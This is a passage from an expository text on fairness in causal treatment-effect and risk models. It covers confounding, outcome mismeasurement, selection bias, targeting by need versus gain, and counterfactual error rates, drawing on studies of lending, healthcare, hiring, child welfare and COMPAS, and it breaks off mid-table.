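Institutions can also discriminate by giving one group a worse version of a treatment. Suppose each week of a course raises the chance of a job by 1 percentage point, and an employment office gave one group ten-week courses and another group four-week courses. If the records list both as "course", the model estimates gains of 10 and 4 points. If the office then requires an estimated gain of at least 5 points, it will refuse the second group because it gave them shorter courses in the past. Treating the two courses as the same treatment violates the consistency assumption, because Y(1) refers to the outcome of a ten-week course in one group and a four-week course in the other.

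Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination*, looked for differences in treatment in four lending datasets. They fitted a causal model to each and estimated the loan terms each woman would have received had she been a man. In New York mortgage records from 2017, the median estimated increase in loan size was about $29,000. About $6,700 of that came directly from sex, and the rest came through characteristics such as income. In Texas, the median increase was about $19,000, with about $2,700 coming directly from sex.

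The analysis assumes that the bank decides the size of the loan. Borrowers presumably have some choice in how much they request, so some of the gap may reflect cheaper homes rather than the bank's caution. The analysis also assumes no hidden confounding.

Getting more of something can put a group at a disadvantage. In a German dataset where men got larger and longer loans, the model predicted that, with the terms offered to women, 8% of the men who defaulted would have repaid and only 1% of the men who repaid would have defaulted. An effect model trained on these records could estimate that lending has worse effects for men, even though the difference is partly due to the size of their loans.

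### Outcomes that the records measure badly

Many records contain a convenient proxy instead of the outcome that matters. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), it predicted patients' healthcare costs instead of their health. Black patients had less access to care, which lowered their costs, so at the same risk score they were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

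That algorithm predicted risk, but the same substitution would distort an effect model. If the outcome is money saved, a programme that prevents hospital stays will appear to do little for people who wouldn't have been admitted anyway. Their health may improve as much as anyone's, but the programme saves little money because little would have been spent on their hospital care without it.

Random recording errors also hurt a group if they are more common there. Suppose the outcome is yes or no. Let α be the share of true "no" cases that the records show as "yes", and β the share of true "yes" cases that they show as "no". If these rates are the same for treated and untreated people, then

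$$\text{recorded effect} = (1 - \alpha - \beta) \times \text{true effect}.$$

If a treatment's true gain is 10 points, error rates of 5% in both directions reduce the recorded gain to 9 points. Error rates of 30% reduce it to 4 points, so a hospital that requires a gain of at least 5 points would not treat the group.

The error rates may also depend on the treatment. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, reanalysed data on the care programme to see how well high cost identified patients with high medical need. Among patients without high need, 64% of those enrolled had high costs, compared with 37% of those not enrolled. Among patients with high need, 13% of those enrolled did not have high costs, compared with 39% of those not enrolled. The researchers attribute these differences to the closer medical supervision that enrolled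 patients get, which raises their costs.

With those error rates, a programme that had no effect on medical need would seem to increase it by about 27 points. That is probably an upper limit on the distortion, because enrolled patients already differed from the others, and this may explain some of the gap in error rates. Guerdan and colleagues developed a correction that lets the error rates differ between treated and untreated people. Its basic form assumes that these rates don't vary with anything else, so it would need to be extended where access to care differs by race.

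Sometimes the recorded outcome is another person's decision. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used an audit study, in which researchers send out made-up applications that are comparable except for one characteristic, in this case the applicant's age. The study covered 40,208 résumés sent to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of applicants aged about 50 or 65.

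The researchers trained models to imitate the employers. They first tried a common fix, deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. The resulting model seemed to favour older applicants slightly when judged against the employers' actual decisions. Its false positive rate (the share of employer-rejected applicants that it selected) was 3.1 percentage points lower for younger applicants.

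The researchers then repaired the data. The résumés were comparable by design, so callback rates should have been equal without discrimination. The researchers estimated how much age had influenced each decision and reversed the most suspect ones until the rates matched. Judged against the repaired decisions, the same model had a false positive rate 4.2 points *higher* for the young. The gap was about 9.5 points for a neural network. Training the first model on repaired data as well cut its gap to 1.7 points but slightly reduced its accuracy.

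Standard fairness checks may do even worse on ordinary hiring data, where age is correlated with other characteristics. The researchers resampled the résumés so that 90% of young applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, which employers valued. The neural network then appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points on the original decisions, but it favoured young applicants by 27 points on the repaired ones.

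The difference in callback rates is solid evidence of discrimination because it comes from a randomised experiment. The figures after repair are less certain. Nobody knows which applicants lost a callback because of their age, and the method that repaired the training data also repaired the test data, which gives it an advantage in the comparison.

### People whom past refusals left out

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. If it was stricter with one group in the past, the people from that group who got loans were more likely to repay than the group's other applicants. A model can therefore pass a fairness check on the repayment records but fail the same check on all applicants.

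For example, suppose that in each of two groups, half of the people who would repay a loan have a credit score of 60 and half have a score of 80. In group A, the lender approved all of them. In group B, it approved everyone with a score of 80 but only a quarter of those with a score of 60. The lender now uses its past loans to design a rule meant to approve 80% of the people in each group who would repay.

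Among group B's past borrowers who repaid, 80% had a score of 80, so a rule that approves only that score seems to meet the target. To meet it in group A, the lender has to approve everyone with a score of 80 and a randomly chosen 60% of those with a score of 60. When the lender applies these rules to all applicants, it approves 80% of the people in group A who would repay but only 50% of those in group B, even though the scores were accurate for everybody and the lender was trying to be fair.

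In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) prove when a decision rule adjusted to be fair on biased records remains unfair in the population, which they call residual unfairness. Their simplest condition compares the scores of people who deserve a favourable decision. If past selection left these people with lower scores in the records than in the population in group A, but higher scores in group B, then equalising true positive rates on the records never favours group B in the population, and some of the resulting rules disadvantage it.

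They point out that this condition is often too strong, because a sensible lender picks higher-scoring applicants in every group. If the cut-offs fall within a certain range, it is enough that past selection raised scores more in one group than in the other across that range. In their simulated loan example, this weaker condition covered every rule that approved between 58% and 95% of creditworthy applicants in the records. The result doesn't apply if past selection distorted both groups equally.

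They also studied New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched people on the street. They trained a model on records of past stops to predict who was carrying a weapon, and adjusted it so that it wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then reweighted the records to match the city's population by police precinct and race:

| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, police records | Estimate for the city's population |
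|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

A stricter adjustment that equalised both kinds of error narrowed the differences, but the rates still ranged from 15% for white people to 22% for white Hispanic people.

The direction of the result is more credible than the exact figures, which depend on a doubtful assumption. Kallus and Zhou had no data on people whom the police didn't stop, so they assumed that within each precinct and racial group these people had similar characteristics to those who were stopped. Those characteristics include the officers' reasons for suspicion, which most people walking down the street would not have given them.

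Their theorems are about predicting outcomes, but checking an effect model for fairness raises the same problem. If caseworkers referred only the most promising members of one group to an employment office, someone who checks the model against the office's files learns little about the rest of that group. Child welfare agencies likewise learn most about the families they chose to investigate, and helping those families can hide how much risk they faced.

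### When a confounded model still makes good decisions

A treatment rule needs only to put each person on the correct side of a threshold. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025), in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning*, argue that confounding therefore does less harm to decisions than to estimates. They define a quantity called boundary bias:

$$\text{boundary bias} = \frac{\text{true effect} - \text{average estimate}}{\text{true effect} - \text{threshold}}.$$

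If it is above 1, confounding has pushed the estimate past the threshold, and more data of the same kind makes the wrong decision more certain. If it is between 0 and 1, confounding has moved the estimate towards the threshold but not across it, so a large enough dataset still gives the right decision. If it is below 0, confounding has pushed the estimate further in the right direction, which reduces mistakes due to chance.

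For group B in the drug example, with a threshold of 5 points, boundary bias is (10 + 14)/(10 − 5), or 4.8, so the argument gives no reason to trust the hospital's decision. If the share of severe cases were only 10 points higher among treated patients than among the others, the estimate would be 6 points and the boundary bias 0.8. With enough records, the hospital would then make the right decision, even though its estimate would be 4 points too low.

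An unconfounded experiment might still be better in that case. Fernández-Loría and Provost prove that, if the estimates are normally distributed and the experiment is unbiased, the confounded data lead to fewer mistakes when

$$\text{boundary bias} < 1 - \sqrt{\gamma},$$

where γ is the variance of the confounded estimate divided by the variance of the experimental one. At 0.8, γ has to be below 0.04, so the hospital would need roughly 25 times as many records as the experiment has patients.

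In tests on 7,700 simulated datasets, models trained on confounded data often led to decisions at least as good as those from models trained on data from a smaller experiment, unless the confounding was extreme. When the confounding was strong enough to cancel the average effect and the confounded and experimental datasets were the same size, the confounded model did as well in only 1.2% of cases.

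They also took an advertising experiment with nearly 14 million observations and deleted some of them to create confounding. The raw comparison then put the effect of the adverts on website visits at 4.08 percentage points, when the true effect was 1.03. A model trained on the confounded data was still better at choosing who should see the adverts than a model trained on 50,000 people from the original experiment, except when only a small fraction of people would see them.

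This is good evidence that confounded data can be useful, but it doesn't cover confounding that differs by group. The researchers created confounding in the 7,700 simulated datasets by adding the same amount to every treated person's outcome. They measured performance across the whole population and acknowledge that confounding that helps overall could harm particular groups.

They also set out conditions under which a confounded model still ranks people correctly. One is that the hidden factor behind treatment has the same relationship with outcomes regardless of a person's recorded characteristics. They consider this a mathematical convenience that practitioners don't need to check. It fails in the drug example because selection for treatment was related to severity only in group B. For fairness, it is one of the most important conditions to question.

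Small biases also matter most when the model is used to rank patients. Suppose the hospital has enough of the drug for half of its patients and gives it to those with the largest predicted gains. The two groups are the same size and both truly gain 10 points, but slight confounding lowers group B's estimate to 9. Group A then gets every dose. The number of recoveries is the same as if the hospital had drawn lots, so a measure of the rule's total benefit would show no loss.

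## Would a perfectly accurate model be fair?

Even if an analyst removed every error described so far and knew the true CATE, τ(x), for every profile, a rule based on it could still assign treatment to one group far more often than another. People could reasonably disagree about whether that was unfair.

Kim and Zubizarreta (2023), in *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning*, construct a simple case with two groups of equal size. The effect depends on one recorded characteristic, x, and equals x³/2, so the treatment helps people with a positive x and harms people with a negative x. Within each group, x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is −1 in the "low" group and +1 in the "high" group. The rule with the best average outcome treats everyone whose x is above 0, which is one standard deviation above the low group's mean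 and one below the high group's. The shares it treats are therefore

$$P(x > 0 \mid \text{low}) = 1 - \Phi(1) \approx 16\%, \qquad P(x > 0 \mid \text{high}) = \Phi(1) \approx 84\%,$$

where Φ(1) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point one standard deviation above its mean. Kim and Zubizarreta report a wider gap, with well under 10% of the low group treated. That figure comes from a single simulated sample of 100 people, and it is unusually lopsided even for a sample of that size.

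### What the gap reflects

Two people with the same x get the same decision whatever their group, so removing group from the inputs would change nothing. Treating half of each group would require moving the cut-off to −1 for the low group and +1 for the high group. This would harm 34% of the low group by treating them and deny 34% of the high group a treatment that would help them. If the treatment is a drug and x is a feature of the disease, the original gap does not seem unfair.

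Kim and Zubizarreta nevertheless call the policy unfair. They warn that the same reasoning could justify stopping and searching one ethnic group more often, or excluding disadvantaged people from healthcare. Whether they are right depends on what x stands for, which the simulation does not specify.

Whether an accurate model is fair also depends on who gains from the treatment. In Cook County, Illinois, judges can release defendants before trial under electronic monitoring. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) estimate that monitoring prevented more missed court dates among white defendants than among Black or Hispanic ones. A rule that ranked people by this effect would therefore tend to select white defendants for monitoring. Monitoring would benefit defendants who would otherwise be in jail and burden those who would otherwise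 go free.

Sometimes a treatment has a smaller effect in one group because of an earlier injustice. *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods* (Rehill and Biddle, 2023) gives the example of a programme that does little for a linguistic minority because nobody offers it in their language. It also cites a study in Niger, where cash transfers helped very poor people more when sent by mobile phone than when handed out as physical cash. Households without a phone received one, and the study covered only areas with a signal. In a wider rollout, people in remote areas would probably have gained less, and a rule that ranked people by effect would have passed over them because they already lacked a phone signal.

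The estimates in these examples could be perfectly correct, but τ(x) is the effect of a programme as it currently runs. Translating the course or extending the phone network would change that effect. A low estimate for a group can be a reason to fix the programme before deciding who gets it.

A gap can also come from a narrow choice of outcome. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes two analyses of an Oregon experiment that offered low-income people Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme. Blood pressure improved among people who previously had little or no healthcare spending. The risk of depression fell most among older people with extensive health problems. An official who ranked people by effect would choose different people depending on which outcome was in the data.

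*Cash versus Kind* (2021), which compared a child nutrition programme in Rwanda with cash grants, found that the households that did better with cash on one outcome were often not the ones that did better with it on another. Giving each household the option that suited it best looked promising for a single outcome, but the expected gains on broad measures of welfare were modest.

### Greatest need or greatest gain

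Many organisations rely on profiling, which gives priority to the people predicted to have the worst outcomes without treatment, Y(0), and never estimate treatment effects. Even an organisation that knew both quantities perfectly would have to choose whether to prioritise the people with the worst Y(0) or those who would benefit most from treatment.

The moral case for need is that people who are badly off have a stronger claim on help, even if others would gain more. Rehill and Biddle argue that a treatment effect is a fact about a programme and doesn't show who deserves it. There is also a practical case, since Y(0) is much easier to estimate than a treatment effect. But Liu and colleagues point out that organisations often assume the people at highest risk also gain most. They think an organisation whose real reason for choosing those people is moral should say so and defend that reason.

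The argument for giving help to the people who would gain most from it is that it can be wasted on people who can't use it. A patient in a coma on a ventilator has a very high risk of further hospital costs, but a community health worker can do little for them yet.

Economists often combine the two by choosing a welfare function, W, that gives an extra dollar more weight when a person has less. The organisation then helps the people for whom W(Y(1)) − W(Y(0)) is largest. Suppose a grant would raise a poor household's monthly spending from \$50 to \$60 and a richer household's from \$100 to \$115. If the organisation compares gains in dollars, the richer household comes first. If W is the logarithm, equal percentage gains count equally, so the poor household comes first because its 20% gain is larger than the richer household's 15%. If the grant would instead raise the richer household's spending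 to \$125, the richer household comes first under both measures.

### How the two compare in trials

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) compared ranking people by need with ranking them by effect in five randomised trials. The trials covered grants to very poor households in India, job training in the United States, smaller kindergarten classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. Sharma and Wilder measured the average effect among the people each method chose for a fixed number of places.

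People in greater need tended to gain more in most of the trials, but the relationship was weak and rarely statistically significant. Ranking by predicted effect clearly beat ranking by need only in the class-size trial. In the other four, the margins of error overlapped, probably because the trials had too few people, or recorded too little about them, for a model to learn who gained.

To simulate a much better model, Sharma and Wilder ranked people by their pseudo-outcomes, which use each person's actual result. Ranking by effect then won in all five trials. This result is an upper limit on what a model could achieve, because a pseudo-outcome includes the luck in a person's result as well as the effect.

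They then created confounding by deleting some treated and untreated people according to their estimated effects. With up to 40% deleted, ranking by the biased estimates still did at least as well as ranking by need when everyone's gains counted equally. Next, they gave more weight to gains for people in greater need. The table converts their results into ratios. Each figure is how many times more a gain must count for a person at the 75th percentile of need than for one at the 25th before ranking by need does better.

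| Trial | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | 30% deleted | 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants in India | 70 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Job training | 26 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Sore throats | 55 | 26 | 16 | 7.4 |
| Acupuncture | 43 | 29 | 6.5 | 18 |
| Class size | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 |

Sharma and Wilder conclude that if the effect estimates are at all accurate, only fairly extreme preferences justify ranking by need. The table supports this when confounding is mild. When it is severe, an ordinary concern for poorer people is enough to justify ranking by need in the Indian and job training trials. With the models' actual predictions, ranking by need did at least as well as ranking by predicted effect in the Indian and sore throat trials, even with no extra weight on people who are worse off.

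As in Fernández-Loría and Provost's simulations, the confounding didn't target any particular group. Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that they compare policies entirely by their results. Someone who thinks the worst-off have a right to go first could accept every number in the table and still rank people by need.

### Evidence from the field

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, studied 4,749 households in rural Kenya that were eligible for cash from a charity. They compared the half predicted to gain most from the money with the half that would be poorest without it. The poorest half consumed 45% less per person, but the effect on consumption was 64% larger in the half predicted to gain most. Households headed by middle-aged people tended to gain more, while those headed by the young or the old were more likely to be poor.

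The working paper found that a planner with a fairly strong preference for redistribution would still choose at least as many of the highest-gaining households as of the poorest ones. The published version, Haushofer and colleagues (2025), concludes that choosing only by poverty is unattractive unless that preference is extreme. The poorest households did gain more on one index of food security, but the researchers discount this result because every household got the same sum, which makes gains per person look smaller in large households. They also suggest removing the barriers that keep the poorest from benefiting, especially for marginalised groups such as migrants and religious minorities.

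Ranking by need can even do worse than a lottery. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment in which New York community colleges sent texts and emails to half of 25,167 students, reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. The reminders raised the share who renewed by the deadline from 37% to 43%. Reminding a random half would have achieved half of the gain from reminding everyone. Reminding the half least likely to renew on their own would have achieved less than a third of it. Reminding the half chosen by a causal forest would have achieved about 68%, and the half chosen by a simpler model about 75%.

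In the simpler model, a reminder multiplies every student's odds of renewing by the same amount, so a reminder that raises one student's chance from 50% to 57% would raise another's only from 5% to 6.5%. The students least likely to renew may well have needed the most help, but a text message was too weak to provide it. Athey and colleagues suggest that colleges could develop different messages for students who respond less.

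Inoue reports a reanalysis of a large American trial of intensive blood pressure treatment. The treatment reduced cardiovascular risk by an average of 9.4 percentage points among people with a predicted benefit and 1.7 points among people chosen for high blood pressure. Neither rule fixes how many people are selected, so these averages don't show how much a clinic with limited places would gain.

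Selecting patients by expected benefit instead of risk can also change which age groups get treatment. In a modelling study of Chinese adults, *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility*, people who qualified for statins only under the benefit rule were younger and had higher cholesterol than those who qualified only under the risk rule.

The most direct field test is Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, which followed 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State. Health workers at one set of clinics contacted patients in order of their predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. Another set of clinics switched to ranking patients by how much care management was predicted to reduce that risk. When the researchers ranked the same patients both ways, the top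 thirds of the two lists shared only about 20% of their patients. Patients at the clinics that switched had 92 fewer visits per 1,000 months of membership than the 188 expected, a drop of about half. The estimated drop was 65 for Black patients, 82 for Hispanic patients and 106 for white patients. The researchers found no difference by race, but the margins of error are too wide to rule one out.

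The size of this result is open to doubt because the clinics weren't assigned at random and all but one of the authors work for the company that provided the service. The numbers also don't match well. Staff engaged about 31% of the patients, and the estimated drop among them was 208 visits. If the service helped only those patients, that implies about 64 fewer visits overall instead of 92, although the margins of error could explain the difference.

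The Kenyan households had already qualified as poor, and the Washington patients were already in the top 30% by risk. The studies therefore support ranking people by gain within a needy group, but provide much less evidence about ranking a whole population that way.

### When a model only advises

Rehill and Biddle argue that the right response to a gap depends on how much power the model has. A model has direct power if its estimates determine who gets a programme. It has indirect power if a person makes the decision using its estimates, which they think is how governments mostly use effect models.

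Standard fairness adjustments make predictions or decisions more equal across groups. Rehill and Biddle accept that this can be useful when a model makes the decisions itself, because otherwise the linguistic minority in their example would lose access to the programme. If the model only informs an official, the same adjustment can hide that the programme is failing that minority. In Kim and Zubizarreta's simulation, the true average effect is −2 in the low group and +2 in the high group. One constraint they propose makes the two groups' average predicted effects nearly equal, which would hide from an official that the treatment harms the low group on average.

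Rehill and Biddle define fairness for a model with indirect power as giving decision-makers the information they need to judge for themselves what is just. This is a sensible standard for a report on a programme, but it relies heavily on the official's judgement. An accurate model would count as fair even if the official used it to exclude the minority, because Rehill and Biddle regard that as a failure of the official, not of the model.

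But advice shapes decisions too. Rehill and Biddle themselves warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a tool because its workings are hard to question. They also worry that a method built to find differences in effect will encourage governments to restrict programmes that should be open to everyone, though they had no evidence that this had happened yet. Liu and colleagues go further and treat building a predictive model as a policy intervention in itself, because it turns some of an organisation's goals into numbers and leaves out others.

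The influence of a model's advice varies a great deal. Swiss caseworkers mostly ignored the program that ranked courses for their clients. In Washington, health workers got a ranked list each month and were told to start at the top, but they were not told which method had produced the list. The workers made all the calls themselves, but the model largely determined whom they called first. An organisation can measure its own model's influence by recording how often staff depart from the ranking.

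## Which fairness criteria ask who would fare badly without treatment?

Organisations that help the people at greatest risk need to predict Y(0), the outcome without that help. A fair model of Y(0) would be about equally accurate for every group. Past records are a poor test of this because some of the people in them received help. If a model correctly predicts that someone would fare badly without help, and help then prevents that outcome, the prediction looks like a false alarm.

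### Why observed outcomes mislead

In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Amanda Coston and colleagues imagine teachers who use a model to predict which students will fail an exam, so they can offer them tutoring. Every tutored student passes, but the tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys get it.

Suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, and 40 of each would fail without a tutor. Twenty of those 40 boys get a tutor and pass, while none of the girls get one. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor flags 40 boys and 40 girls. It flags 20 of the 80 boys who pass and none of the 60 girls who pass, so its false positive rate seems to be 25% for boys and 0% for girls. The model looks unfair to boys, although it made no mistakes. To equalise the two rates, the model would have to stop flagging boys who need a tutor or start flagging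 15 girls who don't.

Giving boys and girls the same access to tutoring wouldn't solve the problem. In Coston and colleagues' second classroom example, both are equally likely to get a tutor, but the tutor succeeds only with boys. The same perfect model again has a higher observed false positive rate for boys.

If treatment never harms anyone, the distortion has a simple form:

$$\text{observed rate} = (1 - w) \times \text{true rate} + w \times \text{share flagged among people saved by treatment}.$$

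Here the "true rate" is the share flagged among people who would have done well without treatment, and w is the share of people with good outcomes who needed treatment to get them. For the boys in the first classroom, w is 20/80 and the true rate is zero. The model flagged every boy who did well only because of tutoring, so the observed rate is 25%. Two groups with the same true rate can have different observed rates if one group got treatment more often or benefited more from it.

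### Error rates defined by Y(0)

Coston and colleagues replace the observed outcome with Y(0) in the usual fairness criteria. In this literature, an outcome of 1 is bad, such as failing an exam or returning to hospital. Let Ŷ be 1 if the model flags a person as high-risk and 0 otherwise.

- Counterfactual true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = 1): of the people who would fare badly without treatment, the share whom the model flags.
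- Counterfactual false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = 0): of the people who would be fine without treatment, the share whom the model flags.
- Counterfactual calibration: of the people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% would fare badly if none of them got treatment.
- Counterfactual equalized odds: the counterfactual true and false positive rates are the same in every group.

The counterfactual false negative rate is the share the model misses among people who would fare badly without treatment. In both classrooms, the perfect model has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% for boys and for girls.

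Like the ordinary criteria, these generally can't all hold at once. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, prefer equalized odds because of its link to treatment decisions. Suppose staff act only on the flag and on other information that, among people with the same need, Y(0), is unrelated to both the flag and group membership. Equalized odds then ensures that people with the same need have the same chance of treatment in every group. This guarantee no longer holds if staff overrule the flag more often for one group than for another.

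All of these criteria involve a change of treatment, not a change of sex or race. Coston and colleagues argue that imagining a different sex or race would do harm in this setting. Suppose a girl is likely to fail because her parents and earlier teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If she had been male all along, she might not have needed a tutor, so a model that assessed her on that basis could deny her one.

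### Building the estimate

Nobody observes Y(0), the outcome without treatment, for people who got the treatment. An analyst could check the model only on untreated people, who may not be typical. When someone calls a child welfare hotline about a person with a history of abuse, the agency is more likely to investigate. Its files on such cases also contain more information, so a model may be more or less accurate for them than for calls that nobody investigated.

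A doubly robust estimate uses everyone. It is the untreated half of the pseudo-outcome that effect models use:

1. Fit a model f₀(x) of the outcome among untreated people.
2. Fit a model e(x) of the propensity score.
3. For each person, compute an estimate of Y(0) that corrects f₀(x) with the person's actual outcome if they were untreated:

$$\phi = f_0(x) + \frac{1 - t}{1 - e(x)}\,\bigl(y - f_0(x)\bigr).$$

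4. Within each group, use φ in place of the unknown Y(0):

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\sum \hat{Y}\,\phi}{\sum \phi}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\sum \hat{Y}\,(1 - \phi)}{\sum (1 - \phi)}.$$

To check calibration, the analyst averages φ among people with similar risk scores. The analyst can audit any model this way, including a commercial one whose workings are secret, because the calculation needs only the model's predictions.

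For example, suppose an agency investigates 75% of calls with a certain profile, and f₀ predicts that 40% of these families would come back to the hotline without an investigation. If the agency investigated a call, φ is 0.4. If it didn't and the family came back, φ is 0.4 + 0.6/0.25, or 2.8. If it didn't and the family stayed away, φ is 0.4 − 0.4/0.25, or −1.2. Now suppose f₀ is wrong and 60% would really come back. The average of φ is

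$$0.75 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times (0.6 \times 2.8 - 0.4 \times 1.2) = 0.6,$$

which is correct despite the bad prediction. If f₀ were right and the propensity model wrong, the corrections would average zero and the estimate would again be correct.

The method still assumes consistency and no unmeasured confounding. For overlap, it requires only that people of every profile had some chance of going untreated, not that they also had some chance of being treated. A group that institutions rarely treated is the hardest case for an effect model, but it causes no overlap problem here because the records contain Y(0) for nearly all of its members.

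Weighting fails when every patient with a given profile was treated. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, note that hospitals often offer follow-up care to every patient whose score on a readmission index exceeds a cut-off, so the records contain no untreated patients above it. A randomised trial would solve this, because its control group shows Y(0) for a representative sample. Chen and colleagues also use the trial's treated group, reweighting it to resemble people who would or would not have had the bad outcome without treatment. In their tests, this picked the better of two models more reliably than using the control group alone.

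### Tests on simulated data and child welfare calls

Coston and colleagues first tested the approach on 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew both potential outcomes. Treatment cut the risk of a bad outcome by 90% in both groups, but 71% of one group received it, compared with 40% of the other. If no one had been treated, 40% of people would have had the bad outcome, but 17% did under the simulated decisions.

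One simulation study compared an ordinary model, trained to predict the observed outcome, with a counterfactual model, trained on untreated people to predict Y(0), the outcome without treatment. The counterfactual model performed better when evaluated against the true Y(0), although the ordinary model seemed better when evaluated against observed outcomes. Doubly robust estimates of performance came closest to the results based on the true Y(0). The test conditions were favourable because there was no hidden confounding and both models used in the doubly robust estimate had the right form.

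They then used records of over 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with more than 1,000 characteristics per call. The treatment was an investigation, and the bad outcome was another referral to the hotline within six months. The ordinary model again seemed better on observed outcomes, and the two models seemed equally good on uninvestigated calls alone. According to the doubly robust estimates, the counterfactual model was better, and the ordinary one underestimated the risk for both Black and white families.

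The choice of test also changed the conclusion about race. The counterfactual model looked poorly calibrated by race when tested on observed outcomes, because the agency had investigated Black families more often and investigations reduced the risk of another referral. It was well calibrated for both groups when tested on the doubly robust estimates.

Nobody knows the true Y(0) for these families, so the researchers compared the models' scores with how each call was handled. After an investigation, social workers may offer a family services or, in the most serious cases, place a child outside the home. A good risk model's scores should rise with the severity of these decisions. The counterfactual model's scores did, but the ordinary model rated more of the uninvestigated calls as high-risk than of any other category.

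They also tested how well the scores predicted placement outside the home. They used the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. The ordinary model scored 0.48 and the counterfactual model 0.62, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. If the agency investigated the riskiest half of calls, which was about its current rate, the ordinary model would catch about 50% of the cases that ended in placement, no more than random selection would, and the counterfactual model would catch 73%.

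This is strong evidence that the ordinary model was bad at finding the cases social workers considered most serious. It is weaker evidence of fairness, because the test assumes the social workers' judgement was sound. If they were quicker to remove children from Black families, a model could do well on this test by reproducing their bias.

### When equal observed rates are enough

Coston and colleagues prove that equal observed rates imply equal counterfactual rates only under a balance condition, which requires the differences between groups that treatment creates to cancel out exactly. They also give simpler conditions that guarantee this. For equalized odds:

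- The groups have the same rate of bad outcomes, both in the records and without treatment.
- Among people with the same flag and the same Y(0), treatment is unrelated to group.
- The flag, the treatment and Y(1), taken together, follow the same pattern in every group.

These conditions fail if an institution treated one group more readily than another at the same level of risk, or if the groups fare differently with treatment. The balance condition could still hold by coincidence, but the researchers see no reason to expect that. This result concerns the true rates, not estimates of them, so it holds even with hidden confounders.

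To see how much this matters, they applied a standard fairness correction to their simulated data. The correction adjusts the risk scores until the observed error rates are equal. The table uses average scores instead of yes-or-no flags, so a person who would fare badly and has a score of 0.7 counts as 0.3 of a false negative.

| | False negatives, observed | False positives, observed | False negatives, by Y(0) | False positives, by Y(0) |
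|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: group treated more often | 58% | 39% | 50% | 33% |
| Before: group treated less often | 56% | 39% | 50% | 33% |
| After: group treated more often | 63% | 35% | 58% | 30% |
| After: group treated less often | 63% | 35% | 64% | 34% |

The correction removed an observed gap of 2 points and created a true gap of 6 points in false negatives and 4 in false positives. The group that had received less treatment in the past fared worse on both. Another common correction reweights the training data to equalize the groups' observed rates of bad outcomes. The groups' rates without treatment were already equal, and reweighting made them unequal.

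The damage depends on how well the treatment works. When the simulated treatment cut risk by 70% instead of 90%, the gap in false negatives after the first correction was only about 1 point. The researchers didn't run the experiment on the Allegheny data, where error rates were already similar across racial groups.

Mishler and colleagues use another tutoring example to show what can happen when a school acts on a model that passes the ordinary test. In the minority group, 40% of students would fail without a tutor, and 60% of those students already get one. In the majority group, the figures are 20% and 40%. The model has an observed false positive rate of 10% and false negative rate of 20% in both groups.

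Suppose tutoring always works. Students who needed a tutor and got one then pass, so the model flags only 10% of students like them. Students who needed one and didn't get it fail, and the model flags 80% of them. Of all the students who need a tutor, it therefore flags

$$0.6 \times 10\% + 0.4 \times 80\% = 38\%$$

in the minority and 52% in the majority. If the school gives tutors to exactly the students whom the model flags, the share of minority students in need who get one falls from 60% to 38%, while the majority's share rises from 40% to 52%. A model with perfectly equal observed error rates has moved help away from the group with more need.

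### Correcting an existing model

Mishler and colleagues developed a method that takes a model already in use and changes some of its flags at random until the counterfactual error rates are nearly equal. The method chooses four probabilities: for each of two groups, the chance of a final flag for people whom the original model flagged and for people whom it didn't. If a group's original false positive rate is r, its new rate is

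$$\theta_0\,(1 - r) + \theta_1\, r,$$

where θ₁ is the chance of keeping a flag and θ₀ the chance of adding one. The new false negative rate has a similar form. Because these are straight-line functions of the probabilities, a standard technique called linear programming can find the values that minimise total error while keeping the gaps between groups below a chosen limit. The doubly robust estimates supply the original rates.

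They illustrated this with COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and records of 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Y(0) was whether a defendant would reoffend within two years if released before trial. With the limit set at 5 percentage points, the method removed 9% of Black defendants' high-risk flags and flagged 23% of the white defendants whom COMPAS had rated low-risk.

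| | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
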